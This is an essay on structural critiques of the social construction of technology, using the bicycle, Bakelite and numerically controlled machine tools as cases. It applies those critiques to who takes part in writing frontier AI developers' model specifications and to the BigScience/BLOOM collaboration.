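# Structural critiques of the social construction of technology, applied to the few companies that build frontier AI

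## What the social construction of technology says, and how it is studied

Sociologists who use the social construction of technology (SCOT) approach explain the form of a machine or product as the result of negotiation among groups that see different things in it. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker set out the approach in 1984, and it has since become influential in science and technology studies, the field that examines how research and engineering proceed in practice. Structural critics agree that people shape technologies, but they object that SCOT researchers have paid too little attention to how unequal those people are in money, organisation and access. The dispute bears on artificial intelligence because only a few companies, the frontier developers, train models at or near the highest capability of the time.

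The theory itself grew out of quite different material, above all the nineteenth-century bicycle.

### Against an inner logic of technology

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops along its own path, which technical or economic laws fix in advance, and that its effects on society follow from that path. Brey argues in *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* that if this were true, nobody would need to study how a design came about, because studying the inner logic of the technology would be enough.

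A determinist history of the bicycle begins with the high-wheeled "Ordinary" of the 1870s, whose rider sat above a very tall front wheel and turned it directly with the pedals. It treats the Ordinary as an immature stage in the development of the low, chain-driven bicycle with air-filled tyres that people still ride. In this account, the later machine replaced the Ordinary because it was better.

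In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, Pinch and Bijker (1984) argued that scholars of innovation had made this kind of story look more natural than it is. Economists looked for the conditions of success, such as the size of a firm's research effort or the strength of its management, but left out the technology itself. Their models were linear, with an idea passing from basic research through development to production in a rather arbitrary number of stages. Historians did examine technologies in detail, but mostly successful ones. By one count that Pinch and Bijker cite, 25 volumes of *Technology and Culture* contained nine articles on failed innovations. Historians who study only successful designs can easily treat a design's success as the explanation of what happened to it.

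Pinch and Bijker's counter-example is Bakelite, an early synthetic plastic. Many histories attribute the rise of the plastics industry to Bakelite's fine technical properties. Yet for some ten years after the process was published in 1909, hardly anyone recognised the material's value, and the market prospects for synthetic plastics got worse during the First World War. In 1918, the dumping of war supplies of phenol, an ingredient of Bakelite, kept Bakelite's price low enough to compete with celluloid and similar resins. Pinch and Bijker consider it a matter of speculation whether Bakelite would have become prominent without the cheap phenol. One case does not refute determinism in general, but this one does show that properties Bakelite had from the start cannot, on their own, explain a change in its fortunes ten years later.

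The remedy came from the sociology of science, where David Bloor had argued that sociologists should explain true and false beliefs in the same way. For example, they should not say that people believed in X-rays because X-rays exist, but believed in N-rays, a form of radiation that turned out not to exist, because the physicists who reported them were mistaken or ambitious. Pinch and Bijker applied this principle of symmetry to machines. They held that researchers should explain why a machine worked, and cannot use the fact that it worked to explain its success.

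### Relevant groups and interpretive flexibility

The basic unit of a SCOT study is the relevant social group, a set of people who attach the same meaning to an artefact. Its members need not belong to the same organisation, and one person can belong to several groups, as Prell (2009) explains in *Rethinking the Social Construction of Technology through 'Following the Actors'*.

*The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research*, a chapter in a companion to the philosophy of technology, lists bicycle producers, young athletic riders, women cyclists and anti-cyclists among the groups for the Ordinary bicycle. The anti-cyclists did not want to ride, but they count because they had a definite view of what the machine was. The "young men of means and nerve" who rode the Ordinary saw it as a way to impress a lady, and the chapter calls this bicycle the Macho machine. Women saw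 the Unsafe machine, which caught their skirts and from which they often fell a long way.

Interpretive flexibility means that different groups can see the same artefact as different things and design it differently. This goes beyond differences of opinion, because each meaning brings its own problems, and each problem calls for its own changes to the design. Someone who sees the bicycle as the Unsafe machine wants a lower seat, or a frame that leaves room for a skirt. She might also want a change in what women may wear, a solution that involves no engineering. For a young man who rides to show his nerve, the height and danger are part of the attraction, so a lower seat would solve no problem for him.

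So the technical facts leave room for several designs, and the one that results could have been different. SCOT scholars apply the same reasoning to whether an artefact works. Klein and Kleinman (2002), two of the structural critics, explain in their summary of the view in *The Social Construction of Technology* that design stops when the relevant groups accept that the artefact works for them, not because it works in some objective sense. In the 1870s, the same bicycle, the Ordinary, worked for one group and failed for another.

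Pinch and Bijker accordingly describe development as "an alternation of variation and selection" among designs, a phrase Rosen (1993) takes up in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*. Many kinds of bicycle existed side by side in the late nineteenth century, including the low-wheeled "safety" bicycle, whose design took nineteen years to settle. In Rosen's retelling, the crucial groups were women, elderly men and racing cyclists, although the racers had little interest in the problems that concerned the other two.

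### How a dispute over design ends

Closure is the point at which dispute over a design ends and its form settles. Pinch and Bijker describe two mechanisms that can cause it.

In rhetorical closure, somebody declares that no problem remains and no further design is necessary. Closure depends on the relevant groups seeing the problem as solved, which can happen with or without an engineering solution. UMSL's *The Social Construction*, a set of university lecture notes on the bicycle case, uses the advertising of improved safety features as its example. If an advertisement persuades nervous riders that a bicycle is safe, the argument over the safety of its design ends, even if riders fall just as often.

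Closure by redefinition leaves the original problem unresolved and presents the design as the solution to a different one. Dunlop offered the air-filled tyre as the best solution to vibration. Few people liked it, because it was ugly and raised engineering and practical difficulties, and vibration did not trouble sport cyclists. Then the tyre turned out to make bicycles faster, which sport cyclists did care about, and it won over groups that had rejected it. The dispute closed once people accepted the tyre as a way to go faster, a meaning Dunlop had not proposed. Klein and Kleinman compare this to the programmer's joke that a fault in the software is really a feature.

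Prell separates closure, which happens between groups, from stabilisation, which happens by degrees within each group. A design is stable within a group to the extent that its members all mean the same thing by it. One sign of this is that the name gets simpler. In a similar example from the lecture notes, the machine with a diamond frame and air tyres became "the" bicycle, and after 1898 people took these details for granted. People rarely reopen the question after closure.

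The original scheme also includes the wider context, meaning the social, cultural and political setting in which a technology develops, but Pinch and Bijker gave it a small role. In the bicycle case it would cover the conventions about what women could wear and do in public, and the fact that the Ordinary's typical rider had money. Pinch and Bijker mention both when describing the groups, but make little use of them in explaining how the dispute ended. According to Klein and Kleinman, the relations between groups, the rules that order their dealings and the sources of their unequal power "remain largely invisible". Bijker's longer treatment of the bicycle in his 1995 book included more of this background, such as Parliament, advertising and gender mores, and gave manufacturers a larger part. The book also added the technological frame, the shared goals, methods and model examples that guide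 how a group thinks about a technology.

### How researchers carry out a study

Bijker gave two rules for finding the groups and the meanings they attach to a technology. The researcher then follows the principle of symmetry in explaining what the groups did.

Researchers "roll a snowball" by asking a few people who are clearly involved with the technology who else is involved, then putting the same question to the people they name until no new names come up. They interview subjects who are still living. Prell, who studied an information system for young people in Troy, New York, interviewed 37 people directly involved in the project, followed its email list and read transcripts of its meetings. A historian studying the cyclists of the 1870s has to use documents instead, noting who mentions the bicycle, in what terms, and whom they complain about or try to please.

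Bijker took the rule "follow the actors" from the sociologist Bruno Latour. Under this rule, the researcher uses only the distinctions that the people in the case draw themselves, rather than sorting them into predefined classes or industries. If cyclists of the time spoke of women riders as having a problem of their own, then women riders form a group. The rule is meant to avoid reading the present back into the past, as the determinist history of the bicycle does when it calls the Ordinary a stage on the way to something else.

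Bijker did not hold to this rule strictly. He accepted that researchers may also need analytical categories of their own, and his study of the fluorescent lamp uses economists' terms such as "oligopolistic market". He asked readers to treat his concepts as aids to noticing, and warned them against applying the rules like a computer program. This makes the method more sensible but less binding. Klein and Kleinman reply that if judgement is needed anyway, a researcher might do equally well with different concepts. They also say that snowball sampling can miss groups that nobody in the case thinks to name.

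The principle of symmetry requires the researcher to explain successful and failed designs by the same kinds of cause. A researcher who follows it cannot say that the safety bicycle prevailed because it was the better machine, while the Ordinary survived for a time because of vanity. If vanity, fear, fashion and the wish to win races explain what happened to one design, they must also be considered as explanations for what happened to the other. The researcher describes the Ordinary as its admirers saw it, as a machine that did what they wanted, and then asks how that view stopped shaping the design.

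### SCOT and the social shaping of technology

Writers often use "social constructivism" for a family of approaches, and the structural critique applies more strongly to some of them than to others. Brey places SCOT in the strong version, in which the analyst attributes no properties or effects to a technology itself and explains its settled design only by social processes of interpretation and negotiation.

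The broader approach that goes by the name of "social shaping", which Brey calls mild constructivism, keeps the ordinary distinction between the social and the technical. Its practitioners ask how social factors shape technology, and they allow that other factors shape it too. They are willing to say that a machine has certain properties and effects, though usually only relative to a particular social setting, and that its makers have built social biases or politics into it. This leaves more room for interests and economic conditions, such as the costs of production or what an employer stands to gain, whether or not anyone in the case talked about them as part of a machine's meaning. (A third branch, actor-network theory, counts devices and natural forces among the actors.)

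In a social shaping account of the air tyre, researchers can say that the tyre was faster and that this mattered because racing had become important to people whose opinion counted. In a strict SCOT account, they may say only that the relevant groups came to regard the tyre as faster. This restriction keeps researchers from assuming that the better design always wins, but it is hard to follow in this case. Even the lecture notes, which present closure as a social construction, give the tyre's greater speed as the reason the groups accepted it.

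Bakelite raises a similar difficulty, this time an economic one. By Pinch and Bijker's own account, its fortunes turned with a glut of war supplies and a low price. These factors belong to the wider context, the part of their scheme they developed least, rather than to the meanings that groups attached to the plastic.

Klein and Kleinman ask, "What enables one group's interpretation to be embodied in the artifact?" They find that Bijker, in his cases of the bicycle, Bakelite and the electric lamp, repeatedly reports that a group or a design succeeded without specifying what contributed to the success, and that he describes closure as consensus without explaining how the consensus came about. In the bicycle case, he reports that the young men's Macho machine disappeared and that the racers' view of the tyre prevailed over the objections to it, but he explains much less about why those groups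 had the influence they did at the time.

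## Groups that are missing from the account

Snowball sampling relies on participants to name others who were involved. Participants are unlikely to mention people they forgot, ignored or shut out, and even less likely to explain how those people were left out. Klein and Kleinman argue that this can hide a major cause of a design, since an artefact may have taken its final form because certain people had no say in it.

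For example, Ronald Kline and Trevor Pinch studied in 1996 how people in the rural United States altered their cars. Men converted cars into mobile sources of power, while women only operated the new machines, because people conventionally regarded men as the technical experts. If a researcher had asked the men who else worked on these conversions, they would probably have named other men. Kline and Pinch could explain the women's absence because they examined gender roles, which a list of the people who did the work would not have revealed.

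### What a group is able to do

Stewart Russell raised the issue of unequal power in a 1986 response to Pinch and Bijker's paper. He wrote that an explanation of technical change has to show both what groups think about an artefact and "what they are able to do about it". The analyst should relate each group's aims to its place in society and to the knowledge and power it can use to pursue them.

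Pinch and Bijker reported what women thought of the Ordinary bicycle but said little about their means of changing it. Rosen points out in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* that women and elderly men made up more than half of the adult population, yet Pinch and Bijker don't say how many of them cycled or which classes they came from. He credits Russell with the point that, without such details, the analyst treats all groups as equal in power and status, with equal control over technology, and cannot distinguish "women" from "young men of means".

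The same gap can appear when the researcher has found the group. Kline and Pinch also describe a movement against the car, which they say failed because rural people came to see the car's advantages. Klein and Kleinman object that some people surely went on resisting, and that the question is why they had so little effect. To answer it, a researcher would have to compare the movement's organisation and resources with those of the car industry.

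Russell wrote from a Marxist position and drew on labour process theory, which deals with how employers organise and control work. According to a reader's notes on his article at STS Infrastructures, he argued that dominant groups define and use technology, while workers and citizens may have no chance to help design it and may be worse off because of it. A weaver whose employer installs a new loom can have a strong opinion of it. Under Pinch and Bijker's definition, that opinion is a meaning like any other, but the weaver may first see the loom after its design is complete.

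Pinch and Bijker replied in the same year. In the passages quoted in STS Infrastructures' *Science, relativism and the new sociology of technology*, they say they have "no serious quarrel" with Russell's general approach. They say they passed quickly over Marxist work because they were reviewing studies that took the content of technology seriously, and Russell himself admitted that Marxist work had not yet shown how society shapes that content. This was a fair answer at the time, but it explains what they left out of a review without supplying an account of power.

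They conceded more in answering another of Russell's objections, that a model of variation and selection cannot account for variations that never appear. They replied that it can deal with entirely new departures, "provided there is a social group who define some particular problem". But some variations never appear because nobody has formed such a group. Their definition of a relevant group is broad, and another reader, in notes at STS Infrastructures, takes it to include people who suffer from an artefact. Even so, those people must already have come together around a problem, and the researcher must then find them.

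Russell also worried about the political effect of the principle of symmetry. If analysts refuse to say whether a machine really works, they might become equally neutral about machines that take the skill out of people's jobs, or about democratic control of technology. In *Do not despair*, Bijker (1990) answered with a story about Voltaire, whose critics accused him of destroying morality by denying God. Voltaire is supposed to have replied that things were still forbidden, only for other reasons. Bijker meant that the relativism of SCOT is a rule of method, and that researchers who follow it can still take political positions. This answers the political charge but not the question of what different groups are able to do.

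### Issues that never reach the agenda

Langdon Winner, a political theorist, attacked the approach more broadly in a 1991 conference address, published in 1993 as *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty*. In his view, SCOT scholars hold an essentially pluralist picture of society, in which many groups compete politically and none is permanently in control. This picture makes it easy to assume that people who are absent from a dispute do not care much about it.

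Winner thought that SCOT misses groups that others have suppressed or excluded but that still have to live with the technology. He thought it also misses the stage when somebody decides what the dispute will be about, and he complained that constructivists ignore "which decisions never land on the agenda at all". A SCOT study needs a controversy between at least two groups that want different things. If a powerful group can prevent the controversy from starting, the researcher will find only agreement.

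He also criticised constructivists, in Brey's summary, for neglecting the social consequences of technical choices, avoiding moral and political judgement, and disregarding influences on technology that lie beyond the characteristics and actions of any group.

Eduardo Aibar gave the most direct defence in *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology* (1996), which argues that constructivists already have the tools to study what stays off the agenda. One of these is the technological frame. As Brey explains the argument, a researcher can use it to describe the goals, knowledge and practices both of groups that influenced the result and of groups that failed to make themselves heard.

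Another tool is the "script", a term from actor-network theory for the expectations that designers build into a machine about who will use it, where and how. The high-wheeled bicycle suited somebody who wore trousers and could climb to the saddle. By studying the machine, a researcher can work out whom its designers had in mind and whom they did not, even if none of the surviving letters mentions the people left out. The script is the better of the two answers to the problem of missing groups, because the researcher does not depend on participants to name them. It is less helpful for explaining how these people were left out, or whether they tried to get in.

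Aibar also rejects Winner's demand for a moral standpoint from which to criticise technology. He thinks less powerful groups usually know their own ideas and interests quite well but lack the practical tools and resources to make those ideas count. He adds that not all groups are equal and that closure usually does not come from democratic agreement, a part of the constructivist position that he says Winner overlooked.

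At this point Aibar has largely accepted Russell's objection. If resources decide whether a group's ideas count, a study that ignores resources leaves out part of the explanation. He is more hopeful about access. People other than engineers have influenced designs in the past, so he sees nothing in principle that would prevent less powerful groups from doing the same. He also holds that closure is never final if somebody does enough work to reopen the question. How much work that takes, and who has the resources to do it, will vary a good deal between a bicycle and a power station. Aibar admits that sociologists of technology have shown too little explicit concern for political questions.

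### Rules of access

Klein and Kleinman turned these complaints into a research programme in 2002. They argue that people in any period face structures that earlier generations established, and experience them as external and constraining. These structures are formal and informal "rules of play" that give some actors advantages over others. Klein and Kleinman accept that people made the rules, but treat them as given at the time of the design in order to examine their effects.

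Klein and Kleinman recommend that researchers start with concepts that have proved useful in earlier studies instead of following the actors, then apply those concepts and correct them where they do not fit. One benefit is that researchers can compare the participants with these concepts and notice who is missing.

Klein and Kleinman's most useful concept for this purpose is the rule of access. Many designs come out of a forum, such as a committee or a procurement office, and somebody decides who may attend. In an example they take from James March and Johan Olsen's work on organisations, managers may take part either only in decisions at their own level or also in decisions at every level below. The same people with the same opinions will reach different results under the two arrangements, so opinions alone cannot explain the outcome.

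Gordon Adams argued in 1984 that a small group of people make most American defence procurement decisions and can exclude others, so weapons reflect that group's interests. Thomas McNaugher found, by contrast, that many groups can enter the American policy process while a weapon is being developed. Project managers keep adding features to satisfy them, which makes the design hard to finish. Bijker remarked in his own study of the fluorescent lamp that "the public was not informed", which also suggests exclusion, but he did not pursue the point.

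Rules about who gets access affect only groups that exist. Klein and Kleinman point out that many people can share an opinion of a technology without ever organising, because organising takes time, money and some means of finding each other. Other groups exist for reasons that have little to do with the technology. Philip Selznick found that local farming groups influenced the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American public body that generated power. Earlier government farm programmes had created these groups. An identical scheme elsewhere would have met different groups, or perhaps none, and might have turned out differently.

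Even when people organise, the views that reach the designers may not be their own. Robert Michels held that associations which divide up their work create an administrative elite whose interests drift away from those of ordinary members, a tendency he called the iron law of oligarchy. The elite avoids anything that would endanger its own position. Klein and Kleinman suggest that when members of this elite represent the association in a design process, they may build their own preferences into the result. Russell had earlier argued that what looks like one group may be a mixture of subgroups for whom somebody claims to speak. A researcher who records the spokesman's view as "the view of the users" then misses most of the users.

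Klein and Kleinman offer these as concepts to try out. Their cases come mostly from studies of organisations and defence, and they say that the empirical research on technology remains to be done. They ask whether a trade fair deadline or a manufacturer's threat to withdraw sponsorship might have settled the bicycle's design, but they have no evidence that either happened.

### Which objections survive

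In his 1995 book, Bijker responded to the problem of missing groups by advising researchers to use judgement about which groups to include, which good researchers will do anyway. But judgement helps only with groups the researcher has thought of, and the rule to follow the actors discourages the outside knowledge that would bring others to mind. Pinch went further in 1996 and said that critics who accused SCOT of neglecting power "have a point". He denied that this was an inherent limitation and attributed it to the early studies' focus on design.

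Brey reaches a similar verdict on Winner. He argues that most of Winner's points concern the narrow scope of constructivist work, not flaws in its method. Constructivists chose to explain technical change, and can say that doing so doesn't require them to examine consequences, excluded groups or how the agenda is set. The exception is Winner's criticism about influences beyond any group, which Brey regards as a challenge to the explanations themselves.

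This is convincing for consequences and moral judgement, since a historian can explain why the air tyre succeeded without deciding whether it did society any good. It is less convincing for excluded groups. If the lack of women in the workshop helps to explain why the car became a portable engine, then a study that omits it gives a worse explanation of technical change, which is the constructivists' own subject. The objection therefore holds against the snowball method and the rule to follow the actors, at least when researchers use nothing else, but not against the wider idea that groups shape technology. Kline and Pinch's findings about women show that people within the school can correct the fault.

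The charge that SCOT assumes equality also needs qualifying. Aibar clearly does not believe that groups are equal, and it would be hard to find a sociologist who does. Pinch and Bijker left inequality out of the explanation, so readers cannot tell how much it mattered. The hardest objection to answer concerns people who never organise. A technological frame belongs to a group, so describing the frames of unsuccessful groups still leaves these people out.

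Brey also doubts that constructivist studies help excluded groups much in practice. Bijker hoped that showing people how a technology could have been different would encourage democratic control. Brey finds no convincing evidence that it does, and he cites examples from Sheila Jasanoff of powerful actors who used such studies to promote their own interests. He suggests that analysts who want to be politically useful should side openly with the less privileged group and describe the technology from its point of view.

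### Who writes the rules for frontier models

Frontier developers publish documents that set out how their models should behave. These are a good place to look for missing groups because they are public and the developers say something about who wrote them. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, first published its Model Spec in 2024. Anthropic, which develops Claude, calls its document a constitution and uses it in training. Employees write both, and outsiders contribute when the company invites them. For the January 2026 version of its constitution, Anthropic credited a small number of named staff, with the philosopher Amanda Askell as main author, and said that it had also asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments.

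Both companies have tried asking the public. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, recruited about 1,000 American adults to help write a constitution for a chatbot. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Staff then removed duplicates, kept statements with support across the different opinion groups, and reworded them as principles for training.

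By Anthropic's account, about half of the ideas in the public's version overlapped with the company's own constitution. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility. Anthropic trained a research model on each version and found that the two did equally well in tests of language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's version showed less bias across nine social categories. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it reported adding one principle from the exercise, on respect for the rights of disabled people, to the constitution it actually used.

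In a similar exercise published in 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to judge alternative answers to contentious requests, and compared their preferences with its Model Spec. It reported that participants largely agreed with the document, and it adopted some changes where they did not.

These experiments are evidence that it matters who takes part. When outsiders wrote the principles, a good part of the content was different, and the working document came to include a concern for disabled people that the staff had not covered in the same way. But the companies chose the participants and the questions, turned the answers into text, and decided what to adopt. They asked how a chatbot should answer people, but not whether to build a more capable one or how fast, which is the kind of omission Winner had in mind. They also recruited people as individuals, so once the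 survey was over, the participants had no organisation through which to find out what had happened to their suggestions or to object.

### A snowball from one document

The following exercise, done for this report, is a rough test of which groups snowball sampling would find for Anthropic's constitution of January 2026. It uses published credits in place of interviews, and compares the groups found there with a list of seven groups that have a stake in how the model behaves. The list was written before the credits were checked.

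The search for groups starts with the named authors, who lead to colleagues, outside experts, and earlier versions of the model, though a model is an unusual thing to include in a list of social groups. The experts would probably name other specialists. Colleagues in sales and support would name customers, and the document defines roles for businesses that build products on Claude and for the people who use it.

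| Group on the list | Would the snowball find it? |
| --- | --- |
| Businesses that build products on the model | Yes. Staff know them by name, and the document provides for their instructions. |
| Individual users | As a category. Few users have a representative whom a researcher could interview. |
| People whom a conversation affects but who take no part in it | As a concern of the authors, who ask the model to consider them, but with nobody to interview. |
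| Writers whose work went into the training data | Possibly, since some have organised and gone to court. |
| Contractors who write or rate training examples | Only if a member of staff thinks of them. |
| Workers whose employers hand their tasks to the model | Unlikely, as they have no dealings with the authors. |
| People with little or no internet access | Unlikely, for the same reason. |

The groups that are easiest to find share a contract or a profession with the authors. The authors can describe users and people outside the conversation, and may have thought about them carefully, but they have no names to pass on, which snowball sampling requires. These groups are in the same position as the weaver with the loom, except that here the designers have tried to take the absent group's interests into account.

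Real interviews might go further, since a philosopher at an AI company could easily suggest talking to a trade union. The list is also open to criticism, because whoever draws it up chooses what to look for, and a schoolteacher would rightly ask why schools are not on it. But readers can see that choice and dispute it. A group's absence does not prove that the text would have been different if the group had taken part. To find out, somebody has to include the group and compare the results, as Anthropic did with 1,000 Americans.

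### An open project: BigScience

Some researchers tried to change the rules of access. BigScience was an open collaboration that ran for a year and a half from January 2021 and built BLOOM, one of the largest multilingual language models of its time, along with the 1.6-terabyte collection of text used to train it. *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022) describes the project from the inside. The organisers objected that companies trained most such models privately, without oversight from the wider research community or the people the models were most likely to hurt.

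The designers began looking for participants outside their own networks while they were still defining the goals. They approached grassroots organisations, advocacy groups concerned with the internet and equity, and national libraries and universities, and explained where each one's expertise might fit in. Most agreed to a video call, and some who could not join passed on the names of colleagues. In effect, the designers used snowball sampling in reverse, to bring people in. They chose the starting points for geographical spread and for knowledge of fields such as sociolinguistics and regulation, so that the result would depend less on whom they already knew.

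Participants could start working groups, and the original 10 proposals grew to 30 groups. These covered engineering and model design, but also data sources and governance, the carbon footprint and the law. The chairs were supposed to decide by consensus, after addressing the concerns of anyone directly affected or with relevant expertise. The organisers also tried to find chairs from varied backgrounds, and allowed people to pursue research that did not contribute to the model. They wanted to avoid what they call "helicopter research", in which a few institutions develop resources for a community that has no control over them. Akiki and colleagues traced contributions from 308 participants living in 38 countries.

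The project was governed by an ethical charter, which participants wrote in a clearly different way from how companies write their governing documents. They discussed it in live meetings every two weeks and in written comments between meetings. Definitions of shared values provoked strong feelings. Involving people took considerable effort, and more joined in once they had a first draft to react to. To adopt the final version, the organisers used a questionnaire, which left less room for discussion but reached people who had no time for ethical debates. The working groups then applied the charter's values to their own problems. The legal and ethical scholars also produced a licence covering later uses of the model.

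The wider access had some effect on what BigScience built. The data groups deliberately chose which languages to include, whereas developers often use whatever text is easiest to collect from the web. This evidence comes from people who ran the project, and they could not compare BLOOM with a version built by a closed team.

The critics' questions also apply to BigScience. The idea came from discussions between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and two representatives of French public computing, Stéphane Requena and Pierre-François Lavallée, about what the Jean Zay supercomputer, with almost 2,700 graphics processors, could do for AI research. They soon settled on training a language model with around 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. People who joined later had a great deal of say over how to build the model,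 but the question of whether to build a very large language model at all was closer to settled by the time most of them arrived.

The outreach went mainly through organisations. An advocacy group can speak for people without internet access, and including one is certainly better than not. But Michels's warning applies to its staff too, and the people themselves were still absent. Akiki and colleagues recognise part of this problem when they write that a divide in access to technology becomes a divide in data, because people who are not online leave little text behind. Participants on every continent also had difficulty scheduling live meetings, although the organisers found these meetings important for conveying anything complicated.

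The schedule also limited participation. Ideally, the group would have settled the rules for governing data, then looked for sources, then prepared the text. The French supercomputer was available only for a set period, so the working groups had to do as much of this as possible at once, with mixed success. They could open the discussion to several hundred people, but they had to finish it by the time the computer was free.

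## Money, equipment and organisation: what gets a design built

Several hundred people had a say in BLOOM, but they could train it only because France's public computing service had a suitable supercomputer and gave them time on it. Anyone who wants a particular design has to pay for a prototype, keep paying while it works badly, and find a customer for the first units. Klein and Kleinman argue that groups differ greatly in their capacity to shape a technology. They recommend looking at how concentrated or dispersed each group's members are and which resources they have access to.

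### Concentrated makers, scattered buyers

A few large manufacturers can agree on what they want more easily than millions of households can, and each has more at stake in a single product. Klein and Kleinman therefore expect an industry to have more influence on a design than retail customers do. They also quote Robin Williams and David Edge's 1996 review of the field, *The Social Shaping of Technology*, which goes further. It says that final consumers of goods such as household appliances may have little influence on design beyond a "veto power" to adopt the product or not.

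A household's power to refuse a product is weak, because it cannot choose something that nobody has made. In Bijker's study of the fluorescent lamp, lamp manufacturers and electricity companies considered two designs. The high-efficiency lamp would have let people buy less electricity. The high-intensity lamp, which reached the market, kept up sales of both bulbs and electricity. Klein and Kleinman think the companies' concentration and closed discussions may explain this result better than the way they thought about lighting.

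Some buyers are in a much stronger position than households. When the state orders a weapon that nobody else will buy, it can usually dictate what the contractor makes. The contractor's position improves if it can find other customers, and a buyer's improves if it can go to other suppliers. Small, unorganised firms that all need a machine from the same supplier have to take what it offers. Klein and Kleinman apply the same reasoning to workers. Employers are likely to decide the form of factory machinery where labour is fragmented, but they are more likely to negotiate it with unions in countries where both sides are well organised and make policy with the state.

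Klein and Kleinman distinguish four kinds of resource. Money is the most obvious. Labourers could not afford some of the earliest bicycles, so designers had no reason to consider what labourers wanted. The interest of wealthy riders gave manufacturers room to experiment. Political resources are the means to influence public policy. Once magistrates, coroners and police officials took up cycling, the highway authorities felt they had to attend to complaints about the roads.

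Cultural resources are beliefs that most people take for granted, and a group that can appeal to them has an advantage over one that must challenge them. Early twentieth-century advertisers, for example, sold safety razors by associating them with modern life. The last kind of resource, links to existing technologies, works similarly, since people accept a new product more readily if it resembles one they already like. Opponents can also use such links, by connecting a new product with an unpopular one.

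These categories help researchers ask better questions, but they predict little on their own. Richer groups can be expected to get their way more often, and Klein and Kleinman do not say which resource matters most when two groups have different ones. A better test needs a case in which two workable designs existed at the same time and only one had a rich backer.

### Two ways to automate a machine tool

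Machine tools cut metal into parts, and in the 1940s skilled machinists controlled most of them by hand. Engineers wanted a general-purpose machine that would run automatically and could be switched from one part to another by changing a program. The historian David Noble's *Forces of Production* (2011, first published in 1984) traces what happened to their proposals. An EBSCO reference entry lists four approaches: tracer control, plugboard control, record-playback and numerical control. Noble mainly compares the last two.

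With numerical control, a programmer in an office uses a drawing of the part to work out every movement the machine must make, then turns the movements into numbers on a punched tape. The machine reads the tape and cuts the metal. Noble compares this to Joseph-Marie Jacquard's automatic loom of 1804, whose punched cards carried a cloth pattern that somebody had worked out on graph paper.

With record-playback, a machinist makes the first part in the ordinary way while a recorder stores the machine's movements on magnetic tape. Playing the tape makes the machine repeat them. Noble compares this to the later kind of player piano, which reproduced a pianist's actual performance. The machinist can correct a mistake while making the first part, whereas a numerical programmer may discover one only when the machine cuts a trial piece. Record-playback cannot make anything that is beyond a human machinist,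 but Noble estimates that machinists could handle more than 90 per cent of metalworking jobs.

The two methods also put the programming in different places. In 1968 Erik Christenson, a technical consultant with Britain's Trades Union Congress, studied automatic machines in British factories and found six that used record-playback. On these, and on others that workers programmed by hand, machinists had kept control of the work and their pay scale. Christenson did not expect this to last, because most firms wanted to move decisions from the shop floor to the planning department.

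Record-playback's inventors had no particular wish to protect machinists. At General Electric in Schenectady, New York, Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee demonstrated a system in 1947 that reproduced movements to within a thousandth of an inch. Their superior, Harry Palmer, called it a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists", meaning that the company could hire cheaper operators for the rest of the work. But every new part needed a new recording, so the company would still have needed skilled workers to make the programs.

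Many managers disliked this feature. In 1946 the union had won a strike at General Electric with broad support in the town, and the company responded by bargaining harder, campaigning against the union's communist leadership, and tightening discipline in the workshops. Engineers from the project told Noble that one visitor, from a leading machine tool company, said of the machine, "Do what I say, not what I do". He was complaining in part that the system could only copy a machinist, but Noble also takes him to mean that management should give the instructions. Earl Troup, of General Electric, remembered the objection that with record-playback the machinist would still control the machine's speed and output.

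### Who paid for numerical control

Several inventors offered versions of record-playback, but none had much money. Eric Leaver demonstrated one in Canada in 1947, through a company founded with $10,000. Albert Thomas, an independent inventor from Virginia, designed a cheap device that would let a small workshop make its own control tapes without a computer. He licensed his ideas to two small companies, but neither managed to sell them.

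General Electric had the money but stopped spending it on its system, which was unfinished. The system used more than two hundred electronic tubes, and recordings were difficult to stop and restart. The company sold controls only to the builders of machine tools, so small workshops that might have wanted the system never heard of it. Holmes recalled that his group had ideas for answering the critics but no funds to carry them out. Around 1950 the company moved him to other work, he said, "probably to stop me from spending more money".

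Numerical control had faults too, and in its early years it was further from ready for production. But the United States Air Force was paying for its development at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and it needed aircraft parts with curved surfaces. Cutting these required a machine to move along as many as five axes at once, faster than a human operator could manage. The Air Force also wanted to be able to move production between factories during a war.

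Some people in the Air Force disagreed. Thomas Edwards, its first monitor of the MIT project, had long experience in metalworking. In 1951 he told the MIT engineers that recording movements would probably be a much cheaper way to control machine tools, because it did not require a calculation for every thousandth of an inch. He also complained that they were not comparing the methods objectively. He supported a bid by the machine tool builder Giddings and Lewis to use record-playback in a machine for the aircraft manufacturer Lockheed. Giddings and Lewis won the work but later converted the design to numerical control.

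Industry hesitated even after the MIT engineers had demonstrated their machine. Machine tool builders were unsure of a return, had little experience of electronics, and feared that an early model would soon be obsolete. In 1955 Air Force officials solved the problem by changing an existing programme for stockpiling machine tools so that it bought 105 numerically controlled machines. Only three systems existed when the programme began. The officials installed the machines in contractors' factories at government expense and paid the contractors to learn to use them. Noble cites an estimate by Jack Rosenberg, who designed one of the systems, that public spending on the technology came to more than $62 million. In Noble's account, the Air Force created the market for numerical control, and cost-minded manufacturers had little to do with it.

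The order of events is the most useful part of the case for understanding how resources affect design. Buyers judged record-playback on a few demonstrations, and when they did not order it, the company stopped improving it. The government decided to buy numerical control before it was practical, and the orders paid for the development that made it practical. In a 1965 comparison of the two methods, numerical control would look technically superior, but some of that superiority would be a result of the money. Noble adds that each later investment in numerical control made it less realistic to go back to record-playback.

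Military preferences continued to influence the details. The aircraft industry wanted its suppliers' systems to be compatible, and chose punched tape in a format that only a computer could practically prepare. Noble believes it ended up with perhaps the most complex and expensive kind of numerical control then available. In Japan, by contrast, 90 per cent of machines used a simpler and cheaper motor control of the kind Thomas had promoted by 1972, according to a trade journal Noble cites.

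### What historians dispute in Noble's account

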